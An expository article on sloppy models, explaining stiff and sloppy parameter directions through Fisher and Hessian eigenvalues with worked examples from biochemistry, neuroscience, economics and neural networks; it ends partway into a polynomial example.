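# Sloppy models and what their stiff directions identify, from biochemistry and physics to neural networks

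## What is a sloppy model, and what is a stiff direction?

A sloppy model is a mathematical model with many parameters whose predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of those parameters and only weakly on the others. The combinations with strong effects are called stiff, and the rest are called sloppy. Data constrain the stiff combinations tightly but leave the sloppy ones uncertain, sometimes by many powers of ten, yet the fitted model may still predict new measurements well.

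Physicists at Cornell University introduced the idea in the early 2000s while fitting models of signalling inside cells. Researchers have since found the same pattern in other areas, including quantum Monte Carlo calculations, the forces between atoms, particle accelerator design, insect flight and the physics of phase transitions (Transtrum, Machta and colleagues, 2015, *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*).

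### Fitting, and how fast a fit gets worse

A model, in this sense, is a rule that turns parameter values into predictions. In a model of chemical reactions the parameters are mostly rate constants and the predictions are concentrations at chosen times. A modeller has a set of measurements dᵢ, each with noise of typical size σ, and wants the parameter values whose predictions yᵢ come closest to them. Least squares is the usual way to define "closest". It divides each gap between measurement and prediction by σ, squares it, and adds up the results:

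C(θ) = ½ Σᵢ [(dᵢ − yᵢ(θ)) / σ]²

Here θ is the list of parameters and C is the cost. If the noise is Gaussian (a bell curve) and independent between measurements, the θ with the lowest cost also makes the observed data most probable.

Sloppiness concerns how far the parameters can move from the best-fit point before the fit becomes noticeably worse. At that point the slope of the cost is zero in every direction, so the distance depends on the second derivatives of the cost, which measure its curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives.

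*The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010) splits the Hessian of a least-squares problem into two parts. The main part is built from a table of sensitivities, J, which has one row per measurement and one column per parameter. Each entry is the change in that prediction per unit change in that parameter. The main part equals JᵀJ/σ², the transpose of J times J, divided by the noise variance. The other part contains the gaps between data and prediction, and near a good fit it is usually small enough to drop.

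Dropping this term leaves JᵀJ/σ², which is the Fisher information matrix for the case of equal Gaussian errors. More generally, for any model that predicts probabilities, the Fisher matrix measures how distinguishable the predictions become when the parameters change slightly. Unlike the Hessian, which depends on a particular data set, it can be computed from just the model, the planned measurements and the noise level. The two nearly agree around a good fit, so the literature uses them interchangeably.

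Parameters often have different units and sizes, so modelers commonly differentiate with respect to their logarithms, as *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* (Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues, 2007) does for its biochemical models. Changing the logarithm of a rate by 0.01 changes the rate by about 1%, whatever its units. A different choice of parameters gives different numerical results.

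### The ellipsoid of near-equal fits

A symmetric matrix like the Hessian has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, one for each parameter. Multiplying an eigenvector by the matrix only rescales it, by a factor called the eigenvalue, λ. A step of length δ from the best fit along an eigenvector raises the loss by ½λδ². If a modeller tolerates a rise of up to ½, the parameters can move a distance of 1/√λ along that eigenvector. The parameter values within this tolerance fill an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors and whose half-widths are 1/√λ.

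*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), an introduction for systems biologists, shows that if a model is linear in its parameters, each half-width 1/√λ is exactly the standard deviation of the estimate along that axis. For a nonlinear model, 1/√λ approximates this standard deviation, and the approximation improves as data accumulate.

A stiff direction is therefore a short axis with a large eigenvalue, and a sloppy direction is a long axis with a small one. Axis length is proportional to the inverse square root of the eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller means an axis only ten times longer. Transtrum and colleagues describe the cost around the best fit as a long, narrow canyon. Moving along the canyon floor barely changes the fit, while moving up the walls quickly makes it much worse. They report that for real models with ten or more parameters, the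 canyon is typically at least 1000 times longer than it is wide.

Whether a model is sloppy in the full sense depends on its whole list of eigenvalues, not just on having one long axis. Gutenkunst and colleagues plotted these lists for models of growth-factor signalling, a receptor's internal dynamics and the daily biological clock. In each model, the eigenvalues covered more than a factor of a million and were spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each combination of parameters therefore mattered less than the one before by a similar factor, and no obvious gap separated the important combinations from the unimportant ones. A survey of seventeen biological models found the same pattern. Not every model has it, though. When a flat plane was fitted to data, the eigenvalues were all about the same size.

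There is no fixed threshold for calling a model sloppy. Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014), in *Sloppy models can be identifiable*, infer from published examples that a factor of about a thousand between the largest and smallest eigenvalue is enough. *Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* (2026) reports a factor of about a hundred for its own model and calls it "only mildly sloppy", which seems consistent with how the term is used.

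### Two decay rates, worked through

The standard toy case has two parameters. Two substances decay at rates a and b, and an instrument registers only the total:

y(t) = exp(−at) + exp(−bt)

If one rate falls a little and the other rises, the total y(t) hardly changes. Suppose the true rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2, and we measure y at t = 0.5, 1 and 2. The sensitivity of y(t) to the logarithm of a is −at·exp(−at), which gives one column of the sensitivity matrix. The same formula with b in place of a gives the other column.

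| Time | Total y | Change in y per unit of ln a | Change in y per unit of ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.155 | −0.303 | −0.329 |
| 1 | 0.669 | −0.368 | −0.361 |
| 2 | 0.226 | −0.271 | −0.218 |

The two columns are nearly the same, which causes all the difficulty. At each of the three times, raising a by 1% has almost the same effect as raising b by 1%.

Multiplying the table by its transpose gives a two-by-two matrix with 0.3006 and 0.2865 on the diagonal and 0.2918 in the other two entries. Its eigenvalues are 0.585 and 0.00168, a ratio of about 350. The stiff eigenvector, in terms of (ln a, ln b), is (0.716, 0.699). This is close to the sum, so moving along it changes both rates by about the same percentage in the same direction. The sloppy eigenvector is (0.699, −0.716), close to the difference, so one rate rises as the other falls.

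If the measurement noise is 0.01, the standard deviation is 0.01/√0.585, or 1.3%, along the stiff direction and 0.01/√0.00168, or 24%, along the sloppy direction. The ellipse of near-equal fits is therefore about nineteen times as long as it is wide. Because it lies at nearly 45 degrees to the axes of the plot, much of the uncertainty along its long axis carries over to each rate. The uncertainty is about 17% for a and a little more for b, but just under 1% for their geometric mean.

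This example has a stiff direction and a sloppy one, but it is not yet a sloppy model, because two eigenvalues are too few to show even spacing and their ratio of 350 is below the factor of a thousand. The full pattern appears when the sum has many terms. Gutenkunst and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for a sum of 48 exponentials and found it sloppy, like their biological models. They recommend fitting exponentials as a test problem because the cost function and its Hessian are easy to compute.

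### How a prediction can be tight when both parameters are loose

Three quite different pairs of rates give nearly the same measurements. The last two columns show what each pair predicts at times with no measurements.

| a | b | y(0.5) | y(1) | y(2) | y(1.5) | y(5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.155 | 0.669 | 0.226 | 0.388 | 0.0092 |
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 1.149 | 0.668 | 0.234 | 0.393 | 0.0123 |
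| 1.095 | 1.095 | 1.157 | 0.669 | 0.224 | 0.387 | 0.0084 |

At the three measured times, the second and third pairs give totals within 0.01 of the first pair's, which is the size of the noise. The two rates in the third pair are equal, so an experimenter with these data could not tell whether there are two decay rates or one. Still, all three pairs give nearly the same total at t = 1.5.

The general formula for the variance of a prediction is gᵀF⁻¹g, where g is the vector of the prediction's sensitivities to the parameters and F is the Fisher matrix. For t = 1.5, g is (−0.335, −0.298), which points almost along the stiff direction, and the prediction is 0.388 ± 0.008. Its error is only 2%, even though the two parameters have errors of 17% each.

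The errors in a and b are large but strongly correlated (−0.994), so if a is too high, b is too low by almost the matching amount. If someone had instead measured the two rates in separate experiments, each to the same 17% but with uncorrelated errors, the prediction would be 0.39 ± 0.08, an error ten times as large. Gutenkunst and colleagues make this argument for sloppy models in general, and conclude that fitting all the parameters together constrains predictions much more efficiently than measuring them one by one.

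Not every prediction is this well constrained. At t = 5 the total depends mostly on the slower rate, and the second pair predicts a total a third larger than the first. The amount of the first substance alone at t = 1 is about 0.37 ± 0.06, as uncertain as the rate that governs it. Transtrum and colleagues explain in their 2015 review that predictions stay constrained as long as they depend on the same stiff combinations as the data. Grabowski, Nałęcz-Jawecki and Lipniacki (2023) give a biochemical example in *Predictive power of non-identifiable models*. They modelled a signalling cascade and used one variable's measured response to a well-chosen stimulus to predict its response to other stimuli, although every parameter of the model remained undetermined.

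The ellipse is an approximation, and it is inaccurate even in this small example. If it were exact, moving one standard deviation along the sloppy direction would raise the cost by 0.5 either way. The cost actually rises by 0.02 one way and by 1.9 the other. The first rise is so small because the step ends near a = 1.2 and b = 1, which is the true answer with the labels exchanged. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that linear estimates of uncertainty can be too high or too low. For one prediction of their signalling model, the linear method greatly overstated the uncertainty compared with a calculation that sampled many parameter sets consistent with the data.

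### Structural identifiability, practical identifiability and sloppiness

Statisticians and control engineers had been asking for decades whether data can determine a model's parameters, and their terms are similar enough in meaning to sloppiness that they can be confused with it.

A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect, noiseless data would fix its value. Raman, Anderson and Papachristodoulou (2016), in *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models*, give a mass on a damped spring as an example of a model that fails this test. The model has three parameters (the mass, the damping coefficient and the spring constant), but dividing its equation by the mass shows that the motion depends only on the ratios of the other two to the mass. Doubling all three parameters leaves the motion unchanged, so even a perfect recording of it cannot determine the mass. When a model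 fails in this way, its Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero.

Dufresne, Harrington and Raman (2016), in *The geometry of sloppiness*, prove that the two decay rates, by contrast, are determined by noiseless measurements at two different times, except for which is which. If the times are 1 and 2, the measurements are u + v and u² + v², where u = exp(−a) and v = exp(−b). Squaring the first and subtracting the second gives 2uv, so the sum and product of u and v are both known, and u and v are the two roots of a known quadratic equation. The data don't determine which root belongs to a, so the model is identifiable locally, near the true values, but not globally.

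The same algebra gives the squared difference between u and v as 2(u² + v²) − (u + v)², which here is 0.4521 − 0.4477, or 0.0044. Noise of 0.01 in the first measurement shifts this result by 0.013, three times its original value, and can make it negative, in which case no pair of real rates reproduces the two measurements.

A parameter is practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data at hand determine it to a useful precision. *A Systematic Computational Framework for Practical Identifiability Analysis in Mathematical Models* (2025) notes that the concept still has no universally accepted mathematical definition. In *On structural and practical identifiability*, Wieland, Hauber and colleagues (2021) propose calling a model practically identifiable from its data if every parameter has a finite confidence interval. They distrust intervals from the Fisher matrix and recommend the profile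 likelihood, which is computed by fixing one parameter at a series of values and refitting all the others each time to measure how much worse the fit becomes.

For the rate a in the worked example, with data lying exactly on the true curve, the profile likelihood gives a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 1.44, and the Fisher matrix gives 0.72 to 1.40. Both intervals are finite, so a is practically identifiable by Wieland and colleagues' definition. A modeller who needs a to within 5% would still call it practically unidentifiable. This disagreement seems to be more about what the estimate is for than about the mathematics.

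A model can be both sloppy and fully identifiable. Sloppiness depends on the relative sizes of the eigenvalues, whereas practical identifiability depends on how large they are once the noise is taken into account. If the noise in the example is reduced from 0.01 to 0.0001, the uncertainty falls to 0.013% along the stiff direction and 0.24% along the sloppy one. Both rates are then estimated very precisely, but the ratio of the eigenvalues is still 350. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, give the example of the standard cosmological model fitted to the cosmic microwave background. Its eigenvalues have the sloppy pattern, but the measurements are precise enough to determine all of its parameters. Chis and colleagues examined six sloppy biological models and found that all six were structurally identifiable, at least locally.

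A model can also be unidentifiable without being sloppy, as *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (White, Tolman and colleagues, 2016) describes. A typical example is a system with one very fast and one very slow process. Its eigenvalues fall into two clumps with a wide gap between them, and data on the slow process contain no information about the fast one. The paper notes that science has examples of all four combinations of sloppy or not and identifiable or not, and that using "sloppy" as a synonym for "practically unidentifiable" is a common mistake.

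How sloppy a model is also depends on its parameter values. Raman and colleagues rewrote the spring model in terms of its natural frequency and damping ratio, which are identifiable, and added the starting position and speed as parameters. With the same equation and measurements, the largest eigenvalue was 94 times the smallest at a damping ratio of 0.5 and 34 million times the smallest at a damping ratio of 5.

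### Neural networks as models with parameters

A neural network fits the same description as the models above, but is vastly larger. Its parameters are its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network influences another. An input passes through a series of layers, each of which forms weighted sums of the values from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear function to them. These intermediate values are called activations. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps, each meant to reduce the loss, a number that scores how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The loss corresponds to the cost C, and its Hessian is defined as before, as is the Fisher information matrix of a network that outputs probabilities. A weight has no meaning outside the network, unlike a rate constant, which describes a reaction that a chemist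 could study in isolation.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform. Much of their work focuses on individual components, such as single units or small groups of connected units. In the decay example, this would be like studying a and b separately, even though the data and most of the useful predictions depend on their combined effect. If trained networks are sloppy, a few combinations of weights spread over many components might determine a given behaviour, and researchers might do better to look for those combinations than to examine components one at a time.

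In the biological literature, *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) grants that stiff combinations let a model make predictions without measurements of most individual rates, but argues that a successful fit does not identify the mechanism, because models with different mechanisms may fit the data equally well. The case for studying combinations of weights therefore holds only if trained networks are sloppy and knowing a stiff combination tells a researcher something about how the behaviour comes about.

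## What did tests on models of cells and nerve circuits show?

The first evidence for sloppiness came from a model of PC12 cells, which descend from a rat adrenal tumour. These cells multiply in response to epidermal growth factor (EGF) and turn into nerve-like cells after long exposure to nerve growth factor (NGF). Both signals act through a protein called Ras to activate a pair of enzymes known as Erk. EGF activates Erk only briefly, while NGF keeps it active, and biologists suspected that this difference in timing determines whether the cell multiplies or becomes nerve-like.

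### 48 rate constants and 68 data points

Brown, Hill and colleagues described this network with 28 differential equations in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (2004). The equations contained 48 rate constants, most of which nobody had measured precisely. The team fitted the constants to 68 data points from 14 time series of protein activity, which came from seven experiments in four laboratories. The data sets used different units, so the fit also had to determine 11 scale factors, for a total of 59 unknowns.

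Brown and colleagues report that their model, with 59 unknowns and 68 measurements, is just as sloppy when abundant, perfect data generated from the model itself replace the real measurements. The small number of measurements therefore does not by itself explain the loose parameters.

They collected many acceptable fits instead of relying on one best fit. A random walk through parameter space visited parameter sets with a probability proportional to exp(−C), where C is the cost, so good fits turned up often and bad ones rarely. From more than 15,000 sets they kept 704 that were far enough apart in the walk to count as independent. To make a prediction, they ran the model with all 704 and took the spread of the results as the prediction's uncertainty. A wide spread means the data don't constrain the prediction well. If the spread is narrow and an experimental result falls far outside it, the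 model's structure is probably wrong, since adjusting the constants is unlikely to fix the mismatch.

The fit left the individual constants very uncertain. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reports a 95% interval wider than a factor of 50 for each of the 48 constants, and lecture slides by Sethna, one of the physicists in the group, mention a factor of a million for some. The 2004 paper gives a factor of about 1,000 for even the best-determined constant. That figure comes from the fit's covariance matrix, which is a linear approximation, whereas the factor of 50 comes from sampling, so the linear method probably overstated the uncertainty.

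Some combinations of constants were much better determined. Brown and colleagues classify around 80% of the combinations as "soft", their word for sloppy, meaning that they varied by more than a factor of ten across the 704 sets. Sethna counts four or five stiff combinations and 44 sloppy ones. No gap in the eigenvalues separates stiff from sloppy, so the count depends on the chosen cutoff.

The stiffest combination is approximately a ratio of five constants. The numerator contains the rates at which Ras and Raf, the next protein in the chain, are switched off, and the denominator contains constants that promote their activity. Changing this ratio spoils the fit for many proteins in the first few minutes of the response. The second stiffest combination mostly involves a feedback loop from Erk to Sos, the protein that activates Ras, and affects Ras activity at around thirty minutes. The stiffest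 directions in this model therefore centre on recognisable parts of the network. Mutations in Ras and Raf are also among those most likely to cause disease, which Brown and colleagues take as a sign that the analysis found real control points.

More importantly, this loose model correctly predicted the result of a new experiment. The network has a side branch, through an enzyme called PI3K, that can damp the signal to Erk. Brown and colleagues had supposed that this branch keeps the response to EGF brief. If so, blocking PI3K should make the response last, and EGF should turn the cells nerve-like. Across the 704 parameter sets, the model instead predicted, with little spread, that the response would stay brief. When the group treated PC12 cells with a PI3K inhibitor, the response did stay brief, and the cells did not turn nerve-like. Deleting the whole branch from the model raised the error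 of the best fit by only about 30%.

They also simulated cells with disabled Ras, or with disabled Rap1, a related protein on a second side branch. The results resemble those of experiments that another laboratory published in 1998. Disabling Ras interferes with the early response to NGF, and disabling Rap1 interferes with the later, lasting part. The predicted effect of disabling Rap1 is clear within one standard deviation but ambiguous within two.

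The PI3K prediction is the most convincing of the three because it contradicted what the modellers expected. But all three comparisons are qualitative. They test whether the response is early or late and whether it is brief or lasting, and a model could get those right without matching the whole curve.

### The survey of seventeen models

One model could be a special case, so Gutenkunst and colleagues collected 17, including the PC12 model. Most came from BioModels, a public database. The models cover cell division, daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling, and have from about ten to more than 200 parameters.

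The original modelers had not systematically fitted or measured the parameters of most of these models, so there was no common kind of data. Gutenkunst and colleagues instead used each model's own output as its data. They ran the model at its published parameter values, then measured how much the concentrations changed when they varied the parameters. They squared these changes and averaged them across time, every molecule in the model and, where feasible, every experimental condition in the original paper. They divided each concentration by that molecule's maximum so that abundant molecules would not dominate the average.

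This choice also simplifies the Hessian. A model fits its own output perfectly, so the term that modellers usually drop near a good fit is exactly zero. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated the sensitivities by solving an extra set of differential equations alongside the model. Changing each parameter slightly and rerunning the model is unreliable for sloppy models because some of the effects are tiny.

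All 17 models had sloppy spectra, and in all but one the eigenvalues spanned more than a factor of a million. The spectra were calculated assuming complete, continuous records of every molecule, far more data than a cell biologist usually has, so missing measurements can't have caused the sloppiness. Gutenkunst and colleagues also found the pattern with real measurements. They reanalysed a 1987 study of binding to the blood proteins haemoglobin and albumin, which had produced many different parameter sets that fitted the data acceptably, and those sets had the same sloppy spectrum.

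Whether a long, thin ellipsoid makes individual parameters hard to estimate depends on the orientation of its axes. If they lined up with the bare parameters, each stiff direction would be a single well-determined parameter, and each sloppy direction would be a parameter that hardly matters. To check the alignment, Gutenkunst and colleagues compared two lengths for every parameter. The intersection, I, is how far the parameter can move from its best value while all the others stay fixed. The projection, P, is how far it can move when the others can change to compensate. I is proportional to 1/√Hᵢᵢ and P to √(H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, with the same constant, where H is the Hessian. When I/P equals 1, one axis of the ellipsoid lies along the parameter. When I/P is close to zero, nearly all of the parameter's range comes from compensation by the others.

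In the earlier example with two decay rates, the measurements would determine a to within 1.8% if the experimenter knew b, but only to within 17% otherwise, so I/P is about 0.11. Very few parameters in the 17 biological models had an I/P near 1.

Brown and colleagues had already found that changing one constant in the PC12 model by a factor of two, with the rest fixed, made the fit significantly worse for 37 of the 48 constants. Yet every constant could vary by a factor of 50 or more if the others adjusted to compensate. A constant can therefore strongly affect a model's behaviour and still be nearly impossible to estimate from that behaviour. The number of constants that affect the fit also depends on which behaviour is being fitted. When Brown and colleagues judged the model by Erk activity alone, which left ten data points, changing a constant by a factor of two made the fit significantly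 worse for only 9 of the 48.

The stiff eigenvectors in the survey often mixed many parameters, and Gutenkunst and colleagues are wary of reading meaning into them. A stiff eigenvector can contain arbitrary amounts of parameters that hardly matter, because adding them barely changes the behaviour. Sloppy eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues mix with one another. The simple ratio of Ras and Raf constants in the PC12 model is an approximation that keeps only the largest entries of an eigenvector, so the full eigenvector can still mix many parameters.

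### Fitting the constants together or measuring them one by one

Gutenkunst and colleagues then estimated how precisely better data would determine the parameters. They assumed a model that fits perfectly and 100 data points for every parameter, each with an error of 10% of the molecule's maximum. For the PC12 model, this meant 4,800 points instead of 68. They calculated the 95% interval for each parameter from the Hessian. In most of the models, many parameters still had an upper limit more than twice the lower one, and some intervals were far wider.

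These intervals rest on the same linear approximation that seems to have overstated the uncertainty in the PC12 model, so their exact widths may be unreliable. For that model, however, Gutenkunst and colleagues found the pattern qualitatively similar to what sampling gives with the real data. A more serious limitation is that the test uses the experimental conditions studied in the original papers, so it doesn't show what experiments designed to separate the parameters could achieve. Gutenkunst and colleagues grant that exhaustive experiments of that kind would remove the sloppiness.

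If fits leave the constants poorly determined, a biologist might prefer to measure each one directly. Gutenkunst and colleagues simulated such measurements for the PC12 model to see how well they would constrain its prediction of Erk activity after EGF with PI3K blocked. Only 24 of the 48 constants affect that prediction. The team drew 1,000 random parameter sets consistent with measurements of a given precision and looked at how much the predicted curves varied.

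| What the modeller has | Uncertainty of the constants | Predicted Erk activity |
|---|---|---|
| A joint fit to the 14 time series | More than a factor of 50 each | Tight |
| Direct measurements of all 24 | 25% either way | About as tight |
| Direct measurements of 23, and a rough estimate of the last | 25% either way for 23, a total range of 1,000 for the last | Too wide to be useful |

The unmeasured constant in the third row is the rate at which Raf activates Mek, the enzyme just before Erk. Even then, the modeller knows every constant better than after the joint fit but predicts much worse. As with the two decay rates, the errors from separate measurements lack the correlations that keep a joint fit's predictions precise.

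Leaving out any one of about 18 of the 24 constants had a similar effect, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky choice of constant. Other predictions of the model were similarly sensitive to leaving out a constant. Gutenkunst and colleagues add that measuring even one such constant to within 25% inside a living cell would be challenging.

All of this assumes that the model's structure is right. The simulated measurements centre on the best-fit values, but real measurements might not. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong model can fit well, for example when it uses one pathway with adjusted constants to represent two parallel pathways in the cell. A direct measurement might then contradict the fitted value and expose the mistake, but the test doesn't consider this use of direct measurements. The test is therefore good evidence about how to predict with a trusted model, but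 much weaker evidence about how to find out whether a model is trustworthy.

### Similar rhythms from different nerve circuits

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) reached a related result by simulating a small cluster of neurons in the lobster. These neurons produce a steady three-phase rhythm, called the pyloric rhythm, in which the PD neurons fire a burst, then the LP neuron, then the PY neurons. The simplified circuit had seven synapses and three model cells, one of them standing for the PD neurons and their pacemaker. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to a level that overwhelms the receiving cell, and chose each cell from five or six variants with different ion channels. They simulated every combination, 20,250,000 circuits in all.

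About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order. To find those that resembled the animal more closely, Prinz and colleagues measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as burst length and the gaps between bursts, in recordings from 99 lobsters. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total, every feature fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. These circuits included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Prinz and colleagues then picked three of these circuits and, for each, looked for others that differed from it by less than 10% on all 15 features. Each of the three groups had only a few hundred circuits, but most synapses still varied over the whole range.

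The exception was the synapse from LP to PY. It was stronger than 3 nanosiemens, near the bottom of the range, in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, and it is also weak in the real animal. Here the behaviour does constrain an individual parameter, though it sets only an upper limit.

Prinz and colleagues showed that widely different parameters can give nearly the same behaviour, which is one part of sloppiness. They didn't compute a Hessian, so they didn't test for sloppiness itself. The synapses still matter, since almost 98% of the circuits failed. Circuits with identical synapses produced very different patterns when their cells differed. A working circuit needs synapse strengths that suit each other and the cells, which the range of each synapse on its own doesn't show.

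In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can adequately settle how much real circuits vary. The simulations show that such variation is possible in a plausible model, but finding out whether lobster circuits vary this way requires measurements in lobsters. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements showing that membrane currents in the same identified neuron differ severalfold between animals.

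Later modelling has given similar results. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simpler pyloric circuits with closely matched timing, in which seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range. Another study of the three-cell circuit, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, found that changing the synapses disrupts the rhythm less than changing the cells' own ion channels. This fits the earlier simulations, in which the synapses could vary widely.

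### Recordings from living neurons

In *Sloppiness in Spontaneously Active Neuronal Networks*, Panas, Amin and colleagues (2015) used the Fisher matrix to study real neurons. They grew neurons from the rat hippocampus on arrays of 4,096 electrodes and recorded three cultures for 15 minutes at a time over two to four days. They drew 100 random groups of ten neurons from each culture and fitted each group with a model that gives a probability to every possible pattern of firing and silence. The model has 55 parameters, one for each neuron's tendency to fire and one for each pair's tendency to fire together.

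These parameters describe the statistics of the recording. Unlike the synapse strengths in the pyloric model, they don't correspond to physical quantities one could measure separately, and two neurons can be strongly coupled in the model without being directly connected.

The eigenvalues fell off rapidly, and the stiffest direction accounted for around 80% of their sum. Individual neurons changed their firing rates considerably between recordings, but the fitted parameters changed mostly along sloppy directions, so the overall distribution of patterns changed less than the parameters did. After two days, the parameters also began to shift noticeably along stiff directions.

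Panas and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient of the Fisher matrix to find out whether the sensitivity was spread over the whole group. Economists use this coefficient to measure income inequality, and here a high value means that a few entries are much larger than the rest. The real groups had higher values than an artificial group of nearly identical neurons. The large entries belonged mostly to the most active neurons, and the correlation between sensitivity and firing rate was about 0.85 or higher in every culture. Panas and colleagues suggest that a small core of active, stable neurons keeps the network's behaviour steady while the rest can change. They found similar signs of sloppiness, and the same dependence on firing rate, in a recording from a monkey's visual cortex.

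However, part of the link between activity and sensitivity follows from the model's arithmetic. In this type of model, the diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for a neuron's own parameter is the variance of its activity, which Panas and colleagues code as +1 for firing and −1 for silence in each 5-millisecond bin. For a neuron that fires in a fraction p of the bins, this variance is 4p(1 − p), which is about 0.19 at ten spikes per second and 0.002 at one spike every ten seconds, the lowest rate they included. A nearly silent neuron therefore has an insensitive parameter whatever its role in the network. Consistent with this, sensitivity was even more concentrated in one of their control models, in which the neurons fired independently at the observed rates. The finding that sensitivity falls on the active neurons is solid, but it is weaker evidence that those neurons hold the network together.

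In *Cortical state transitions and stimulus response evolve along stiff and sloppy parameter dimensions, respectively*, Ponce-Alvarez, Mochol and colleagues (2020) looked at what happens along the stiff directions when a brain changes its overall behaviour. They recorded from the auditory cortex of six anaesthetised rats and fitted the same kind of 55-parameter model to groups of ten neurons, once for every 100 seconds of recording. Under anaesthesia, the cortex drifts between a synchronised state, in which all the neurons occasionally fall silent together, and a desynchronised one. The researchers tracked these shifts by measuring the fraction of 20-millisecond bins in which no neuron fired.

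As in the cultures, the parameters drifted mostly along sloppy directions. The Fisher matrix stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between matrices half an hour apart, compared with 0.23 for the couplings between neurons. Shifts in the state of the cortex, however, involved the sensitive parameters. In five of the six rats, the firing rates and pairwise correlations with the most sensitive parameters followed these shifts most closely. When the researchers played clicks to the rats, the neurons with the least sensitive parameters responded most in all six animals. Ponce-Alvarez and colleagues suggest that this arrangement lets the cortex register a sound without disturbing its overall state.

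They also split the neurons at the median sensitivity into a stiff half and a sloppy half, though they note that sensitivity is continuous and that these are not two separate kinds of neuron. In every rat, a neuron picked at random from the stiff half fired faster than one picked from the sloppy half at least 96% of the time. The stiff neurons were therefore largely the more active ones, but they were also more central in the network of correlations, and artificial data with the same firing rates and a shared modulation did not reproduce this centrality.

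The stiff directions of the reaction models are spread over many constants, while those of the recorded neurons fall largely on a few cells. The difference probably comes from what the models predict. A reaction rate acts on a signal that many other rates also affect, so a change in one can offset a change in another. In the neuron models, each neuron's firing rate is part of the data, which makes its parameter much easier to determine separately. A result about how concentrated the stiff directions are in one class of models therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

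### Beyond biology

Gutenkunst and colleagues called sloppiness universal in the statistical physicist's sense, meaning that many systems share it for a common underlying reason. They said explicitly that not every model has to be sloppy. The examples from physics and engineering can't show how common sloppiness is among models in general, because they are individual cases that someone had a reason to examine.

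A more recent case comes from economics. *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (Bouchaud, 2024) discusses models that simulate an economy from simple rules for each firm and household. One of the simplest, Mark-0, has about ten parameters, and others have hundreds. In Mark-0, two parameters largely determine whether the economy settles into full employment, collapse, recurring crises or a steady level of unemployment. These are how fast firms hire relative to how fast they fire, and how much debt they may carry before going bankrupt. The remaining parameters mostly shift the boundaries between these outcomes a little.

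Both important parameters in Mark-0 are bare parameters, unlike in the reaction networks. The evidence also differs because it comes from mapping qualitative outcomes. Near a boundary between outcomes, a small change in a parameter can change the outcome, and a parameter that is unimportant in most places may be decisive.

*Duplication-divergence inspired model for growing scientific collaboration networks* presents a recent model of scientific teams that is close to a counterexample, since its eigenvalues span only a factor of about a hundred. Its five parameters, fitted to 1,317 papers from one institute, describe how each paper's authors carry over to the next. The stiffest direction is mainly a single parameter, the share of newcomers among the authors who join a team, which the data determine to about 1.5%. The next is the average number of authors who join divided by the chance that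 a member leaves, determined to about 2%. Even the loosest direction, the share of papers by entirely new teams, has an error of only 15%. No combination remained undetermined, probably in large part because the researchers had designed one summary statistic for each parameter.

That ratio also sets the model's long-run average team size, 4.6 authors per paper. The model overestimates the real team sizes, and only 4 of the 17 yearly averages fall within its 95% range. The data fixed the stiff combination tightly, but the prediction that depends on it was still wrong because the model leaves out some of what determines team size.

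## Why do so many fitted models turn out sloppy?

### When one parameter can offset another

In most fitted models, each measurement combines the effects of many parameters, and a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Transtrum and colleagues attribute the trouble with a sum of exponentials to the choice to observe only the sum. In the collaboration model, by contrast, each parameter had its own summary statistic.

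The more similar the effects of two parameters are, the better the parameters can offset each other. In *The sloppy model universality class and the Vandermonde matrix*, Waterfall, Casey and colleagues (2006) calculated this similarity for a mixture of radioactive substances, with measurements spaced evenly in the logarithm of time. They found that the overlap between the effects of two decay rates is 4r/(1 + r)², where r is the ratio of the rates. An overlap of 1 means the two effects have exactly the same shape, and an overlap of 0 means neither can offset the other.

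| Ratio of the two rates | Overlap of their effects | Stiff eigenvalue divided by sloppy |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.998 | 881 |
| 1.2 | 0.992 | 241 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.331 | 2 |

The ratio of 350 in the earlier example, for rates of 1 and 1.2, came from measurements at only three times. When one substance decays ten times faster than the other, there is almost no sloppiness. With many substances, some rates are bound to be close together. For twelve common radionuclides with half-lives under 100 days, Waterfall and colleagues found that each eigenvalue was nearly ten times smaller than the one before, and the smallest was ten billion times smaller than the largest. They used the correct model and complete data, so the sloppiness can't come from a wrong model or missing measurements.

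Compensation explains why some directions are sloppy. It doesn't explain why the eigenvalues should be spread so evenly.

### The same effect in a cubic polynomial

A polynomial is simple enough to work through completely. Suppose we fit y(t) = a + bt + ct² + dt³ to continuous data on the interval from 0 to 1. The sensitivities of y to the four coefficients are 1, t, t² and t³. Each entry of the Hessian is the integral of the product of two of these, and the integral of tⁱ times tʲ from 0 to 1 is 1/(i + j + 1). The result is the 4 by 4 Hilbert matrix:

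| | a | b | c | d |
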